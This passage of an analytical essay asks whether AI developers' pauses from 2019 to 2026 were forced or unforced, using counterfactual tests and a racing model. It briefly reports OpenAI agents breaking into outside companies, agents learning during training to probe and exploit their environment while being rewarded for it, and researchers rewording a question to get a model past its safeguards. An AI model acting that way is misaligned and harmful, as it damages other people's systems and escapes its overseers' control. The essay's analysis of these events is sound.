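Three motives can be harder to separate. If Alder's speed comes from rivalry, ambition and pressure from investors, and any two would be enough to sustain it, then removing just one would not slow Alder down. An investigator who tested the motives one at a time would wrongly conclude that none mattered.

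Sometimes a possible cause has no effect because another cause has already produced the outcome. Suppose Alder was already using every chip it could buy when Rowan entered the market. If Alder had been moving more slowly, rivalry would have pushed it to full speed, but as it was, Rowan's entry changed nothing. Rowan is like Black, who would have intervened but didn't need to. Courts likewise don't hold someone liable for a harm that another sufficient cause brought about first.

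### Which world to compare with

The but-for test also depends on which alternative to the facts we imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that decades of debate have cast doubt on any simple analysis of causation in terms of what would otherwise have happened. The test is hard to apply to AI developers partly because "without rivals" can mean at least three things.

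We can't clearly say how fast some developers would have gone if their rivals had never existed, because those developers might not have existed either. OpenAI, for example, was founded in response to Google.

We could instead imagine that the rivals vanish today. Alder would keep its staff, plans and contracts for computing power. If it had promised to buy far more chips than it could afford at its present size, it would still have to grow quickly to pay for them. It might therefore keep racing for years, and we might conclude that rivalry had never mattered, even if Alder signed the contracts because it feared its rivals. To find the full effect of rivalry, we would have to imagine the rivals vanishing before Alder signed.

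Finally, we could imagine that the rivals remain but slow down too. This can give a different answer from imagining them away, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms. In the example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, suppose the disaster rate is a constant 0.8 whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold. A firm with no rival would race, because racing instead of pacing would add (1 − g)α = 1 to its profit growth rate, which is more than 0.8. If two firms raced together, each would gain only (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. Both would therefore earn more by pacing together, and they could sustain this in equilibrium.

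The same firm would therefore race if it had no rivals, but might pace if it had a rival that paced. Someone who studied only the first situation would conclude that rivalry did not cause the firm's speed, and would overlook an agreement that could slow it down.

The right comparison depends on what the developer has claimed. If it says it would slow down if its rivals did, we should ask what it would do if they verifiably slowed down, which could happen. If it says it never wanted to build such powerful AI and only started because of competition, we have to ask what it would have done at the start without competitors.

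## Which pauses by AI developers were unforced?

AI developers have paused more often than one might expect from companies in a race, but they have mostly delayed releases while training continued, which does little to slow the development of frontier models. In the best-documented cases, developers halted training only twice, both times partially and in the second half of 2026.

### Two early delays

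In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Nobody is known to have pressed OpenAI to wait. OpenAI lost little by waiting nine months, since it had no products to sell, and two graduate students had published a model of similar size by August.

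Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research. It wanted more time for testing and worried that a release would speed up competition. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when holding it back could no longer prevent a race. Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, which would make this the most expensive delay. But Anthropic was small then and might have struggled to serve millions of users.

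### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years, Axios reported. The company judged the model too dangerous for the public and offered it only to vetted organisations. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

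Ordinary customers therefore waited nine weeks. Anthropic's researchers already had the model, and the company kept developing new ones. It also used the wait to test Fable 5's safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them.

Anthropic made the decision itself, and there are no reports that a government asked it to hold the model back. It presumably lost some sales, since it later charged twice as much for this class of model as for Opus, previously its best. But its revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when it made its first operating profit (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*).

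Anthropic may have had too little computing power to serve such a demanding model to everyone, in which case it gave up less by restricting it. The company ran short of computing power during the summer. If it already lacked the chips in April, part of its restraint was like that of Cedar, the hypothetical developer that paused for safety while its chips were about to run out.

### The June export order

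At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to cut off all foreigners from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

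Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that recalling every model with such a weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

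The warning reportedly came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. In June, Fortune (2026) described media reports that Amazon's researchers had reworded a question to get Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and had taken their findings to the White House.

The department first let Anthropic restore access for some trusted partners, then lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new safeguard that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time.

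This was a forced pause. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order and could not have defied it on acceptable terms. Fortune (2026) also cited a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which is evidence that the company would not have paused without the order.

The White House adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic, saying it had "refused to fix" the weakness. If he was right, the company could have avoided the order by acting sooner. It would then share responsibility for the suspension, but the suspension would still have been forced.

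### What 19 days cost Anthropic

Nobody has published a figure for the revenue Anthropic lost because of the suspension, but its accounts put some limits on how large the loss could be. Almost all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue still more than doubled. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which began on the day Fable 5 came back. Some customers may have switched to a rival in June and stayed there, but in his report on the third quarter, Nolan mentions price cuts and expensive computing power but not the suspension.

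A rough calculation also points to a modest loss. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, which is about $2.4 billion over 19 days. If the two suspended models would have brought in a fifth of this, and their users bought nothing from Anthropic instead, the company would have lost about $500 million, or 4% of the quarter's revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because many users could fall back on older Claude models, which the order did not affect.

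Subscribers were supposed to have Fable 5 at no extra charge for fourteen days, until 22 June, but the suspension made it unavailable for ten of those days. Anthropic later extended their full access to 12 July.

The damage to its prospects also seems to have been small. In FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), a forecaster compared predictions made before and after the order:

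| Forecast | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue rate in May 2027 (median) | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Value 90 days after listing (median) | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Value 90 days after listing (pessimistic case) | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing by 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |

The forecaster attributed the higher median value to SpaceX's successful listing. The order mainly made bad outcomes worse and more likely, and half to three-quarters of that effect disappeared once the government lifted the order. Anthropic then listed about four weeks earlier than the median forecast, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

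Some harm remained, because investors now know that the government can switch off the company's best product overnight. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists this as a risk and warns of "significant reputational harm" if it happens again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also mentions "material revenue losses", but in connection with its February dispute with the government.

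Anthropic lost little ground to OpenAI, partly because the government was restraining OpenAI too. OpenAI did not release its competing model, GPT-5.6, to the general public until eight days after Fable 5 returned.

The suspension is therefore good evidence that a leading developer can survive a short interruption. It was harsher in one way than a training halt of the same length, because it stopped sales at once. But customers knew that the government was responsible and that Anthropic wanted to resume sales. They might react differently to a company that chose to stop, especially if it gave no end date. Nineteen days is also too short to show what would happen if rivals had three months or a year to get ahead.

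### GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release its next model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

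OpenAI agreed. It released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July, after the administration approved. The wider release was delayed by at most 13 days, and training continued during that time. OpenAI has not said what it lost from the delay.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). It was literally voluntary, since OpenAI received a request and no order, but the company gave no safety reason of its own for the delay. The Information reported that Altman told staff the government had asked for the limited release, which he called the best path to a wide one. OpenAI also objected to the process publicly, saying it did not want the government to control access this way permanently because that kept the best tools from people who needed them, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

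The request may also have carried a threat. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Even without that warning, OpenAI could have inferred a threat from what had just happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI's position was close to that of Hazel, the hypothetical developer that paused because a regulator had threatened to order a pause. OpenAI would almost certainly have released the model widely on 26 June if the government had not intervened, so its delay was not unforced. It is less clear whether the delay was forced, because OpenAI could have launched and waited for an order, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it would have survived one. But OpenAI had to decide while Fable 5 was still suspended and nobody knew how long the suspension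 would last.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI was preparing Astra, its next major model, when its agents broke into outside companies in July. Over the following weeks it stopped several kinds of work:

- **Running models in research.** Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a safer, more limited version fairly quickly.
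- **Some training.** For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release.
- **Work on Astra.** On 7 August it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
- **Its largest planned run.** It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

The first, second and fourth measures appear in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI has not said when the largest run was due to start, so the exact length of the delay is unknown. Although other research and product work continued, Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development for safety.

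OpenAI said that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the incident alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI does not seem to have fallen behind. It released Astra in early September and announced within days that an even stronger model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Like the June suspension, this suggests that a frontier developer can interrupt important work for a few weeks and remain competitive.

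Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. An accident does not remove a company's alternatives the way an order does, though people often say that strong evidence "forces" a decision, such as a doctor's decision to operate after a bad scan. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that summer that their models had entered outside systems, and neither is known to have halted training in response. Their incidents were less serious, but their example suggests that OpenAI could have continued training on acceptable terms, at least for a few weeks.

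OpenAI's own rules also called for a pause. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, had committed it to pausing development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that level for Astra's hacking abilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI wrote those rules and could have changed them, as Anthropic had changed its own in February.

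No government is known to have ordered the pause. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did face political pressure, though. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished in August by Rep. Lieu's office, described growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI may have hoped to prevent such a law, but it also had an obvious reason to pause without one, since it had just lost control of its own agents.

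### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run, announced on 30 November, is the only known halt in training that did not come in the few weeks after a serious accident at the same company. Anthropic made the decision alone and gave safety as the reason, and nobody is known to have ordered the delay.

Anthropic also chose a comfortable time to delay the run. It had priced its shares twelve days earlier, so it had plenty of money and no longer had to worry that a pause would spoil the listing. Its other research continued, and because it had been short of chips in the summer, it may have had good commercial uses for the ones the delay freed. These facts make the delay weaker evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice, but they make it more likely that the company could have gone ahead as planned. What Anthropic lost by delaying will become clearer once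 the run has started and rivals have released their next models.

### The verdicts

The table applies the four tests to each case. Question marks show doubtful results.

| Case | What stopped | Option test | Reason test | Counterfactual test | Republican test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full release | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass? | Unforced |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Release | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass? | Unforced |
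| Mythos Preview, April–June 2026 | General release | Pass? | Pass | Pass? | Fail? | Probably unforced |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Existing sales | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Forced |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | General release | Pass? | Fail | Fail | Fail | Not unforced, possibly forced |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Some training, and Astra's release | Pass | Pass | Pass? | Fail | Probably unforced |
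| Anthropic, from November 2026 | One pretraining run | Pass | Pass? | Pass? | Fail | Probably unforced |

The results of the republican test changed as the government's power over developers became clear. In June the government withdrew two models with a letter that gave Anthropic no detailed reasons. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined the legal questions it raised. Since that letter, every American developer has worked under a power that looks close to arbitrary, although courts might limit it. The government probably already had this power in April, though nobody had yet used it on an AI model, so the test's result for Mythos Preview is doubtful.

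### Pausing after a public failure

Some critics would give OpenAI no credit for its summer pause, because it stopped only after its agents had broken into other companies. By then it needed to repair its systems and its reputation, and almost any business would have paused in that position.

This objection is partly right, because OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. A company that paused when it first saw such signs would have shown more restraint than one that waited for the damage.

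But a developer that pauses late, after an incident, can still be pausing by choice. The incident gives it a better reason to pause without forcing it to. Evidence that OpenAI stopped only because it feared the public or the government would count against calling the pause unforced. The timing suggests otherwise for at least part of the pause, since OpenAI says it restricted its research systems immediately after the incident. It also kept its largest run on hold for more than two weeks after the shorter training pause had ended.

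OpenAI's response to Astra is more impressive, because Astra had no part in the incident and had not harmed anyone. OpenAI restricted work on it the day after concluding that it might be dangerous. The company was no doubt more alert after July, so even this decision was not completely independent of the failure. But OpenAI acted on a forecast of harm, which is what supporters of a safety pause want developers to do.

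### Restraint that suits the company

Another complaint is that developers pause when it is good for business, since calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is very powerful. People made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019 and Mythos Preview in 2026. The Next Web described Fable 5's launch as "carefully calibrated for maximum commercial impact" because it came about a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares.

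Even if Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview purely for publicity, the pause would have been unforced, because the company would have been free to release the model. Whether a pause is unforced doesn't depend on how selfish the motive is or how much good the pause does. The commercial motive matters for judging how much the company would give up for safety when nobody is watching and sales would suffer.

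Mythos Preview offers only limited evidence on that question, because Anthropic prospered during the restriction. But the publicity had drawbacks too. Axios thought the April announcement had prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, and two months later the administration shut down Anthropic's best models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (reported in Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

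A pause would be more convincing evidence if the developer had little publicity or sales to gain from it. For example, a developer could stop a promising training run without announcing it and let embedded evaluators confirm the reason later. If developers have already made such pauses, outsiders don't know about them, so the public record may include too few pauses and too high a share that benefited the developer.
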